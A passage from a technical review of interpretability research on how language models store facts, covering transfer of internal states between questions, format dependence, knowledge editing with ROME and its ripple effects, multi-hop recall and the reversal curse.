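| Qwen 7B | plain | 51.2% | 50.2% (36.8 to 60.8) |
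| Llama 8B | plain | 46.2% | 19.7% (1.5 to 34.2) |
| Gemma 9B | with start token | 65.0% | 48.7% (32.4 to 61.4) |

These shifts are between answers that the models would almost never write. In the small models with plain input, the typical total probability of all the scored answers was about one in 40,000 for Llama and one in 250 million for Gemma, partly because the experiment accepts only the exact published wording followed by a line break. When the models wrote freely, a single recorded change reproduced the exact answer they would have given for the new name in only 5% to 23% of cases.

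The results look much better when measured by the first token of the free answer. After the borrowed change, the models' most likely next token matched the one the new name would have produced in 75% to 88% of cases, compared with 13% to 44% before the change. With the same method and questions, the borrowed change reproduced between 42% and 67% of the shift. A score based on the top answer would have suggested a nearly complete transfer, as Wang and Xu's does.

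Some of the positive results may also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran 223 planned tests and corrected for chance within each family of related tests. Correcting for all 223 together changed 26 conclusions, including the finding that the borrowed change beats predicting no change in the small Llama model on the first set of entities. On that set, the same finding held for the small Qwen model, as did every comparison for Gemma with its start token and for the larger Qwen and Llama models. On the last new set of entities, the borrowed change did not beat predicting no change in any of the small models with plain input, even when correcting only within families. The new entities mostly came with relations and wordings from earlier sets, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of question.

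### What the two questions share

In the small models with plain input, the borrowed change reduced the error in the shared shift by 34% to 62%. No interval for the question-specific part lay entirely above zero on any of the three sets of entities. So most of what transferred from one question to the other in these models was a shift common to both.

This shift may be plain association. JDeveloper is an Oracle product, and text about it often mentions Oracle, so its name could make "Oracle Corporation" more likely in almost any sentence. Some attention heads in Pythia 2.8B behave this way, making "basketball" more likely after Michael Jordan's name even when the question is about his country. Enough such heads together would produce a shared shift. This would be a kind of fan-out, since later components would be reading the entity's state, but a collection of narrow associations could produce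 it just as easily.

Some of the shared shift could also come from answers that repeat part of the entity's name. Leaving out questions with such answers brought the scores of both Gemma models with plain input close to zero, but changed the other scores by at most five points. The rest of the shift could still reflect something vague, such as a name that makes companies more likely answers in general.

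The failure on the question-specific part has at least two possible explanations. The internal state may depend on the question in small models, or the method may lose information. Borrowing the state from rewordings of the same question helps to separate them. This cut the question-specific error by about 40% in the small Qwen model, but by only 13% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. Since even a reworded question carried over badly in Llama and Gemma, the results suggest a problem with the method or the missing start token in those models. In Qwen, the change of question seems to matter.

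Larger models did better, though the evidence is mixed. In the two new sets of entities, the borrowed change reduced the question-specific error by 34% to 36% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the change for a different replacement reduced it by 5% at most. Both models passed the planned tests on the first set, but only Llama passed on the second. The effect sizes are better evidence than the tests, because a method that always pushed each question slightly towards its own answer would also have passed.

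### The same change in both questions

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded how the representation changed when they replaced the name in "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?", prompts that mention no particular attribute. They added this same change to both the developer question and the language question, only at the name's tokens. If the answer to the developer question then moves towards Oracle and the answer to the language question towards Java, the difference must come from how the later layers use the change in each question.

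They found such a difference in all six models, this time with the start token in place for Llama and Gemma. The same change reduced the question-specific error in 60 to 83 of the 99 groups, depending on the model. The average reduction was 0.16 to 1.69 nats, or 18% to 50% of the average question-specific shift. Random changes of the same size, and the change for a different replacement, reduced the error by at most 0.22 nats. The result is again weakest for the small Llama model, where the advantage over both controls disappears under the stricter correction.

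This is the best evidence so far that one state can serve two questions. It also fits the poorer results above, because the earlier method also changed the states at the tokens after the name. By halfway through the network, those tokens may already have picked up something that suits the source question, such as a bias towards Java, which would interfere with the developer question. This explanation is only a guess, because Chen and colleagues list several other differences between the two experiments.

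When added only at the name's tokens, the borrowed change also worked 85% to 96% as well as the real one across the six models. The real change, taken from the developer question itself, removed 32% to 58% of the overall error, and the borrowed change, taken from a question about the other relation, removed 28% to 54%. Most of the error that the borrowed change left therefore has little to do with switching questions. Halfway through the layers, part of the information about the entity has already moved to later tokens, where a change at the name alone can't alter it.

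Model families differ in where the later layers get the information. Chen and colleagues blocked attention, in the upper half of the network, from the answer's position to the name. In Qwen and Llama, the borrowed change at the name then kept only 3% to 15% of its effect, so the answer depends on attention heads that read the name directly. In Gemma it kept more than half, presumably because other tokens pass the information on.

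As with other swaps, a vector that only identified JDeveloper could also have produced these results. This is less likely for relations that linear maps read well, because the intervention was halfway through the network, where the maps that Lu, Liu and colleagues fitted also worked. For those relations, the inserted change probably contained the new attribute itself.

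## The same fact asked in different formats

The fifth test asks for the same fact in different formats, whereas the earlier swaps between relations changed what was asked about an entity and mostly kept one format. A model may complete "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", answer "What is the capital city of France?", pick Paris from four choices and judge the statement "The capital city of France is Paris" to be true. If the model has one record of France, it should use that record in all four cases.

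Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) concluded in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that models largely encode a fact separately for each format. Their experiments show that knowledge depends on format far more than it would in a database. They show less clearly that the storage is separate, because one shared record with a different extractor for each format could produce much the same results.

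### Facts that appear in one format first

The first experiment tracked OLMo-3-7B across 105 versions saved during training. It covered 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, landmarks' countries, companies' headquarters and musicians' instruments. Elhelo and colleagues asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings each. A fact counted as known in a format once the probability of the answer's first token, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, averaged more than 0.6 over the ten wordings. A format counted as mastered once the model knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

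Let *E(f, t)* be the first checkpoint at which the model knows fact *f* in format *t*, *E(f, t̄)* the first at which it knows the fact in any other format, and *E(·, t)* the first at which it has mastered the format. If all formats use one source, then

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

If the model learns to answer multiple-choice questions at step 99,000 and first correctly completes the sentence about France's capital at step 200,000, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by that step.

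Elhelo and colleagues excluded 349 of the 1,380 fact-format pairs, half of them because the fact had appeared in that format first. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9% contradicted the prediction. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, 50.3% did.

| Format | Mastered at training step | Facts that appeared on time |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 70,000 | 47.4% |
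| Open question | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choosing the wrong answer | 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | after the main pretraining | 65.3% |

The failure rate of nearly half is less serious than it seems because the test is strict. When a format first counts as mastered, the model may still be missing up to three quarters of the facts in that format, and each missing fact that it already knows in another format counts as a failure. A fact the model learns in the new format one checkpoint late also counts the same as one it never learns there.

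The prediction also assumes that a fact is either stored or not. A single record could instead get stronger during training, and picking Paris from a list could take a weaker record than producing it unaided. The model would then know many facts in multiple choice before it could state them, which is roughly what happened. Facts that first appeared in sentence completion appeared on time in the other formats 62% to 94% of the time. For facts that first appeared in one of the two multiple-choice formats, the rate was only 3% to 42%, excluding true-or-false checks. Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing one.

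### Does a fact's difficulty depend on the format?

Elhelo and colleagues also ran a statistical test that allows some facts and some formats to be harder than others. They split the log probability of the right answer into parts:

$$\log P = m + K_f + B_t + C_{f,t} + \text{noise}$$

Here *m* is the overall average, *K* is how well the model knows the fact, *B* is how easy the format is, *C* is the effect specific to one pairing of fact and format, and the noise is the variation among wordings. They argue that *C* should be zero if there is a single source. The test rejected the hypothesis that *C* is zero at every checkpoint. In the final 7-billion-parameter model, the pairings accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact, 3% for the format and 39% for the wording.

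The 23% is good evidence that the model's success depends on particular combinations of fact and format, but a single record of each fact could also produce it. For example, a well-known fact might have a probability of 0.9 in both multiple choice and open questions, while a weakly stored one has 0.9 in multiple choice and 0.3 in open questions. Switching from multiple choice to open questions then leaves the first fact's log probability unchanged and lowers the second's by 1.1, so *C* isn't zero, although the facts differ only in how strongly the model has stored them. The facts also come from five relations, so a format that works better for capitals than for instruments adds to the 23%.

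Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the gap between recognising and producing an answer under more controlled conditions. They fine-tuned eight models on sentences about 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, without training them on any questions. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. Davidson and colleagues then updated the models using the same training sentences, rewritten with new answers. The models stopped giving the old answers to open questions, but when asked whether an answer was correct, they confirmed both the old one and the new one. This suggests two stores, only one of which the update changed, but a single record could produce the same result if it kept traces of the old answer and verifying needs only a trace. Nothing in the new text contradicted the old answers, either.

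Current commercial models show a similar gap. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 with little reasoning gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as stored if a model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning, the same models fail to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked about them in other ways. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store these facts but have trouble recalling them. They tested only the models' answers, so they can't rule out a separate store that works only for text like the original passage.

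### Searching for parts that serve one fact in one format

To look inside the models, Elhelo and colleagues adapted a method from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023). They used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion, so these results don't come from the model they had followed through training. For each fact and format, they trained a mask, a list of on-off switches for every attention head and every MLP neuron. The training minimised a sum of four penalties:

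$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{nec} + \mathcal{L}_{suff} + \mathcal{L}_{spec} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{spar}$$

The first penalty is for necessity: switching off the selected parts should leave the model no more likely than chance to give the right answer. The second is for sufficiency: when "France" is replaced with a string of x's, restoring only the selected parts to their activity in the original prompt should make the model answer "Paris" again. The third is for specificity, and penalises any effect of either intervention on other facts in the same format or on the same fact in other formats. The fourth keeps the number of selected parts small.

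They dropped sentence completion, which doesn't suit chat models, and for some relations added questions that need two facts. They used only facts that a model answered well in every format, and tested the masks on new wordings.

For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts selected by the masks lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on the target, depending on the format, and by at most 8% on anything else. Restoring those parts recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the name was hidden. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy by 10% to 93% on the target and by at most 2% elsewhere.

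Elhelo and colleagues had required that the masks for one fact share no parts. When they lifted this rule, the masks for two formats still shared only about 5% of their neurons and 0.6% of their heads. Random selections from the same layers shared 0.4% of their neurons, so the formats do have a small core of neurons in common.

Formats differed in how cleanly the search could separate them. The separation score averages how much of the target's accuracy survived, how much other facts changed and how much other formats changed, so zero means a perfectly clean separation. True-or-false checks scored 0.25 and choosing the wrong answer 0.24, compared with 0.15 for ordinary multiple choice, 0.13 for filling in a blank and 0.12 for open questions. The high scores don't necessarily mean more sharing, since a mask also scores badly if it fails to remove its own target, and accuracy usually dropped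 least for choosing the wrong answer. But in separate tests on pairs of formats, removing the parts for a recognition format damaged other formats more than removing the parts for open questions or blanks.

Attempts to delete facts also suggest that formats are partly independent. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that when a model is trained to forget a fact in one format, the fact stays mostly intact in others. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models forget much less when tested on questions that were not in the training. However, such training could suppress a particular kind of answer without changing the stored fact.

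### Reasoning step by step

If the formats have separate encodings, a model that writes out its reasoning might use several of them. When Gemma-2-9B had to name the country a landmark is in, removing the parts for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% if it reasoned first. Elhelo and colleagues then instead removed the parts for the other format whose removal did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning.

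So reasoning makes a model less dependent on the parts used for one format and more vulnerable to losing others. This could happen without separate stores of facts. A model that writes "The Colosseum is in Italy" before choosing from a list has produced the answer as a sentence and only has to match it to an option. In a longer text, the missing parts can also cause errors at more points.

Reasoning may help for other reasons too. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, which suggests the extra computation helps whatever the words are. Including related facts in the reasoning helped further.

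### One record with several readers

Elhelo and colleagues reject the explanation that the vector at "France" contains "Paris" and that different components extract it for an open question and for a list of choices. If this were right, they argue, removing the components that extract facts for one format should harm every fact in that format, and removing the shared record of a fact should harm that fact in every format, but they observed neither effect.

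But the specificity penalty made both outcomes unlikely, because it discourages selecting any part that serves every fact in a format or one fact in every format. The masks show that separable parts exist, but not that the model has no shared parts or that shared parts matter less. Testing on new wordings doesn't resolve this, because it only confirms that the selected parts are also separable for those wordings.

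The distinction matters for fan-out, although Elhelo and colleagues also argue that it makes no difference because any extractor tied to both a fact and a format already encodes the fact. Every country in their data has a different capital, so a neuron that helps turn "Paris" into a written answer would look specific to France even if it responded only to "Paris" in the vector it read. Restoring that neuron when the name is hidden would also bring the answer back, so the neuron would pass all three tests without linking France to Paris.

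The wording of the prompts provides a further argument for a shared state. In the sample prompts, the open question and the multiple-choice question are identical until the choices appear, so the vector at "France" must be the same in both. If removing some parts of the model harms only the multiple-choice answer, the model must process the two formats differently after the name. It may read different copies of "Paris" from the same vector, read the same copy through different components, or use the vector only to identify France and look up the capital later. All three start from the same state, but the last doesn't require that state to contain the capital. The argument doesn't cover true-or-false checks, because their instructions differ before the name.

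It would help to know the layers and token positions of the selected parts, but Elhelo and colleagues don't report them. The search also favours neurons over heads. It divides the size penalty for heads by the number of heads and the penalty for neurons by the number of neurons, which is about a hundred times larger, so selecting one head adds as much to the penalty as selecting about a hundred neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, the masks trained without the no-sharing rule contained no heads. Since heads do much of the extraction in the models examined so far, the search is poorly suited to finding extractors that differ by format.

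The low overlap between masks is weak evidence too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for the components behind a copying task, using either common or rare words. The searches selected different connections for the two kinds of word, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated searches with the same kind of word gave different results. Their tests did detect the difference in a control task that involved two mechanisms. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that for 77% of facts in Llama-3-8B, rewording the question changed which neurons seemed to store the fact. Elhelo and colleagues' masks are more robust, since they carry over to new wordings. But without two independent searches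 for the same fact in the same format, we don't know how much overlap to expect.

Two studies provide independent evidence that different question formats need their own late steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B select an option soon after the end of the list of options and determine which letter to write only later. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied relations such as "opposite of" in four models with up to 72 billion parameters. The attention heads that most affected the answer had nearly unrelated outputs for open and multiple-choice questions about the same relation, while a different group of heads represented the relation similarly in both formats. These experiments don't involve stored facts about entities, but they show that a model can have a common representation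 and still use different components to answer in each format.

How much the formats share probably also depends on training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on biographies and questions mixed together, only about 9% of the weights relevant to recall were changed substantially by both kinds of text, but these shared weights accounted for more than half of the model's performance. When the two were trained in separate stages, the shared set was smaller and accounted for about half as much of the performance.

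### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful test would edit the entity's vector without changing the question format. Countries' official languages are a good choice because Rohweder and colleagues' linear map matched OLMo-3-7B's answers for them every time. The experimenter would fit the map using only open questions, then edit the vector at "France" halfway through the layers so that the map gives "Japanese". They would make the same edit in a multiple-choice question, a sentence with a blank and a true-or-false check.

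If the answer changes to Japanese in every format, the model reads the same copy of the attribute for all of them. If it changes only in the open question, the model uses separate copies for the other formats or looks the language up elsewhere. Replacing the whole vector with Japan's would help distinguish these two cases, because a lookup that needs only the country's identity should return Japanese after the swap even though the edit didn't affect it.

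An edit might make "Japanese" more likely in every context, so the experiment needs controls. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses suitable ones for sums written as symbols, words or code. It transfers neuron activity from a format in which the model solves a sum to one in which it fails, and compares the effect with that of transferring activity from a different sum or using randomly chosen neurons. For facts, the equivalent controls would be an edit towards a different language and a random edit of the same size. The model should also still answer "Paris" when asked for France's capital.

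Switching off the parts selected by the masks only at the name, and then only at later tokens, would also show whether they help to build the record or to read it. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) made a similar comparison between text and image versions of the same task. Components for the two versions were interchangeable where the model processed the question and where it produced the answer, but not where it processed the text or image. If the model uses one shared record for every format, we would expect the opposite pattern for facts, with interchangeable parts at the name and different ones near the answer.

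## Whether a change to one fact reaches the facts that depend on it

Suppose someone changes a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A person who came to believe this would also conclude that the tower is in Italy and expect the people living around it to speak Italian. They would not change their beliefs about its height, or about its time zone, since Rome and Paris share one. A database row for the tower would still contain "France" and "French" after its city was changed to Rome, so a plain record fails the sixth test.

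A record can be correct without inferring any of its facts from the others. An encyclopaedia can give the Eiffel Tower's city, country and language in separate sentences, and if a vandal changes the city, we blame the vandal for the mismatch. Nearly all training text puts the tower in both Paris and France, so a model that stores the two facts separately predicts that text as well as one that derives the country from the city. Training therefore gives little reward for linking the two facts, because the link matters only when the city changes.

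The reply seems right about accuracy, but accepting it means granting the point about world models. It also leaves out a way facts can depend on each other without a link between stored entries. The model could store only the tower's city and, when asked for the country, get it from what it has stored about that city. Changing the city would then change the country at once, as in a database where the tower's row points to the row for Paris.

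### Overwriting one fact

The best-known method for changing a stored fact came out of an attempt to find where GPT-2 keeps it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run gives "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the last run they add the same noise but restore one saved vector. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it brings back:

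$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, one vector restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of an MLP layer recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of an attention layer recovered at most 1.6. This was early evidence for the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described a year later.

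Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one MLP layer, using a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treated the layer's second matrix, *W*, as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. The key *k* is the layer's activity at the last token of the name, averaged over 50 short texts that end in that name. The value *v* is an output vector that makes the model give the new attribute, and an optimiser searches for it. The new matrix is

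$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

Multiplying this by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarises which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and using it keeps the disturbance to other memories small. This change is permanent, unlike edits through linear maps, which change the vector at a name during a single run.

On CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, the edited GPT-2 preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of 7,500 test cases and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

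None of these scores covers facts that ought to change along with the edited one. The search for *v* even discourages some of these changes, because it penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Text written by edited models still shows signs of wider effects. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 described him working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and credited him with inventing the first vaccine. The model had apparently brought in things associated with medicine, although the vaccine claim does not follow from the edit.

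### Whether the edit replaces the old fact

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that stores that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. At each layer, they used causal tracing to measure the share of the lost probability that restoring vectors recovered, and compared it with the success of a ROME edit in the same layer.

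Tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editors usually change, but edits still worked on them. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

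Meng and colleagues reported that edits generalise best in the middle layers, where tracing effects are also largest. The two match on average over many facts, but the location of a particular fact barely helps predict where to edit it. Hase and colleagues found a link between tracing effects and edit success in a variant of the task where the edit, like the tracing, has to recover the right answer from a noisy name. Even there, the choice of layer predicted edit success much better than the tracing effects did.

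A likely explanation is that the edit overrides the old fact without removing it. A strong signal for "Rome" from layer 6 can outweigh a weaker one for "Paris" from layer 17. The model could then still retrieve the old fact whenever a question reaches it by another route. This seemed to happen in Davidson and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which confirmed both the old answer and the new one. This makes it harder to tell why an edit fails to change dependent facts. The model may still give France as the country because it stores the country separately, or because it still stores "Paris".

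### Measuring the ripples

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests which other facts change after an edit. Its edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular entities, with averages of about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then also give Prince as a sibling of Nicholas, and include Nicholas among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. Its answer for Prince's mother should stay the same.

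The researchers scored only edits that had worked, and asked only about facts that the model had known beforehand. They tested ROME, its extension MEMIT, which can make many edits at once, and MEND, which uses a second network to turn a training step into a local edit. These are the average accuracies for GPT-2 on four kinds of question:

| What the question tests | Prince example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
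|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new attribute | Professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Reaching the edit through another entity | Siblings of the label's founder | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Scores were much higher on questions that used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at 87% or more in every setting. With these questions included, the three methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the models, which had up to 20 billion parameters.

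The last row of the table is as much evidence against the record view as the other rows are against the world-model view. GPT-2 answered these questions correctly before the edit, but got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards. If the model stored a person's facts as independent fields in a record, changing the siblings would not change its answer about the mother. The editing methods may be at fault, since all three change weights that the model also uses for other things. But the methods may also partly explain the poor scores in the other rows, so neither failure directly shows how the model stores facts.

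Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME for each of three models. The model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it avoided answering or produced something wrong or unrelated. If every dependent fact had its own undisturbed entry, we would expect the old answer much more often.

The results for popular entities fit the idea that the model stores facts as separate entries. After ROME edited GPT-J, the model got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on each edit. Training text also repeats those facts more often, so the model probably stores each one more firmly.

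For the most informative comparison, the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", then asked the same questions. On random facts, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters averaged 82.5% with this method, compared with 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3 averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% on the three sets, although it did worse on logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer. The comparison is not exact, because each method was scored on the edits it had managed to make. Still, it suggests that a model can work out many consequences of a fact it has just read, and that editing the same fact into its weights doesn't lead it to do so.

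Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treats an edited fact and its neighbours as a joint problem, and cites ChainEdit, which spreads edits along chains of logical rules. Such methods may well make models more consistent, but this would be weak evidence that a model's own facts constrain one another, because the editing method supplies the links. ROME's accuracy rose steadily with model size in the tests by Cohen and colleagues, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far larger.

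### Reaching a fact through an entity that the question leaves out

A question can name one entity but be about another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a model must either identify Texas first or use a direct association between Dallas and Austin. If it identifies Texas first, its answer depends on an intermediate fact, just as the tower's country might depend on its city.

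Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute has 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to the output "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin.

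The substitute only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the result on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and Claude answered with other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, made Claude answer Sacramento. Claude therefore represents Texas internally without reading the word, and a later step finds the capital of whichever state is represented.

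The model also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. If Dallas moved to California, the path through the state would give Sacramento and the direct path would still favour Austin, so the model's answer would depend on which was stronger. It is unclear how often models take the longer path. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successful cases.

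Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such chains with 82,020 questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer with a shortcut, for example if it already gave Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that six Llama and Pythia models got right with ones that the models got wrong despite recalling each fact correctly on its own.

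They used Patchscopes to read out the middle entity. From the vector at the end of "Imagine", the models produced "John Lennon" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether its final answer was right. In the 32-layer models, the name first appeared on average between layers 5 and 12. Yoko Ono usually appeared later, at the last token of the prompt.

The layers that enrich a name with facts are mostly early ones. A name in the text passes through all of them, but the model's representation of John Lennon forms only after some have already run. If the facts about his marriage are in one of those earlier layers, the model can't use them. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, in which they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the model again from there. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one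 choice of layers corrected the answer.

That range is an upper limit because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the middle entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and 11.9 when it was wrong, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

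The same failure is clearer in small transformers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained 8-layer models on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with many two-step questions built from those facts. In training, 2,000 of the facts appeared only on their own, never in two-step questions. The models eventually answered new two-step questions well when the second step used one of the other facts, but when it used one of these 2,000, accuracy stayed near chance however long the models were trained.

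The model formed a common state for each middle entity. As training went on, it increasingly gave the same answer when the researchers replaced the vector for an entity reached through one fact with the vector for the same entity reached through a different fact. The failure came from the upper layers, which could not look up isolated facts from that state. When a question needs one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers learn to look up a fact about a middle entity only if training requires it.

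In these transformers, a fact can serve as a second step only if the upper layers hold a second copy of it. A newly edited fact, like the isolated ones, lacks this copy. ROME changes a single layer, using a key taken from the last token of the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince, and if an internal state for Prince forms above the edited layer, the edit can't act on it. This may explain why so few edits reached questions of that kind.

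The researchers also trained a model whose top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that each fact is available in both halves. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second step rose to 97% when the first step used an ordinary fact and to 84% when it used another isolated fact. On sentences built from real facts, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively. A standard model can get a similar benefit by writing out the name that links the two steps, as the small transformers with trainable vectors did on chained questions.

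A model can also learn a fact in one direction and fail to answer a question that runs in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model produced the name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the description only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but in only 33% of those cases could it name the celebrity when given the parent. Neither failure occurs if the fact is in the prompt. Meng and colleagues likewise needed two edits to link Seattle and the Space Needle in both directions. This would happen if models stored each fact under its subject's name, since the reverse fact has a different subject. Part of the cause is the training method. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal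 Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, largely fixed the problem by also training on text in reverse order.

### Facts stated in the prompt

Models handle consequences much better when they have just read the fact. While reading, they build a representation that resembles a table in one respect. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B short texts in which several people or objects each have several attributes. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Using a linear map, the researchers could read two numbers from the vector at each attribute, one for the entity's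 place in the order of mention and one for the relation's. "Berlin" is therefore in row 2, column 2.

The attributes form a grid when plotted along the two main directions. Moving an attribute's vector out of its cell made the model less likely to give that attribute as the answer. Shifting the column number in the question made the model favour the attribute from the next column. Shifts in random directions had little or no effect. The grid is close to a literal record, held in the model's activity rather than its weights, and nothing about the grid itself makes one cell depend on another.

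Family relations are a better test of dependence because they constrain one another. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models above about 10 billion parameters could usually answer questions about unstated relations, such as who Carol's grandmother is, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

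To see how the models stored these relations, the researchers took the vectors at "Eve" from a text in which Daisy has a daughter Eve, and put them in place of the vectors at the first "Beth". If the model had attached "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, as it seems to attach attributes to well-known names, it would have gone on treating Daisy as her mother. Instead it answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol. Eve had taken over Beth's place in the family, including a relation stated later in the text. The model therefore represents the family's structure separately from the names that fill it. To a good approximation, the vector at a name is a sum:

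$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{place}}(s)$$

Here *n* is the name and *s* is its place in the structure. Adding the difference between the vectors for two people's places to one person's vector, and subtracting it from the other's, made the model answer as if they had swapped places.

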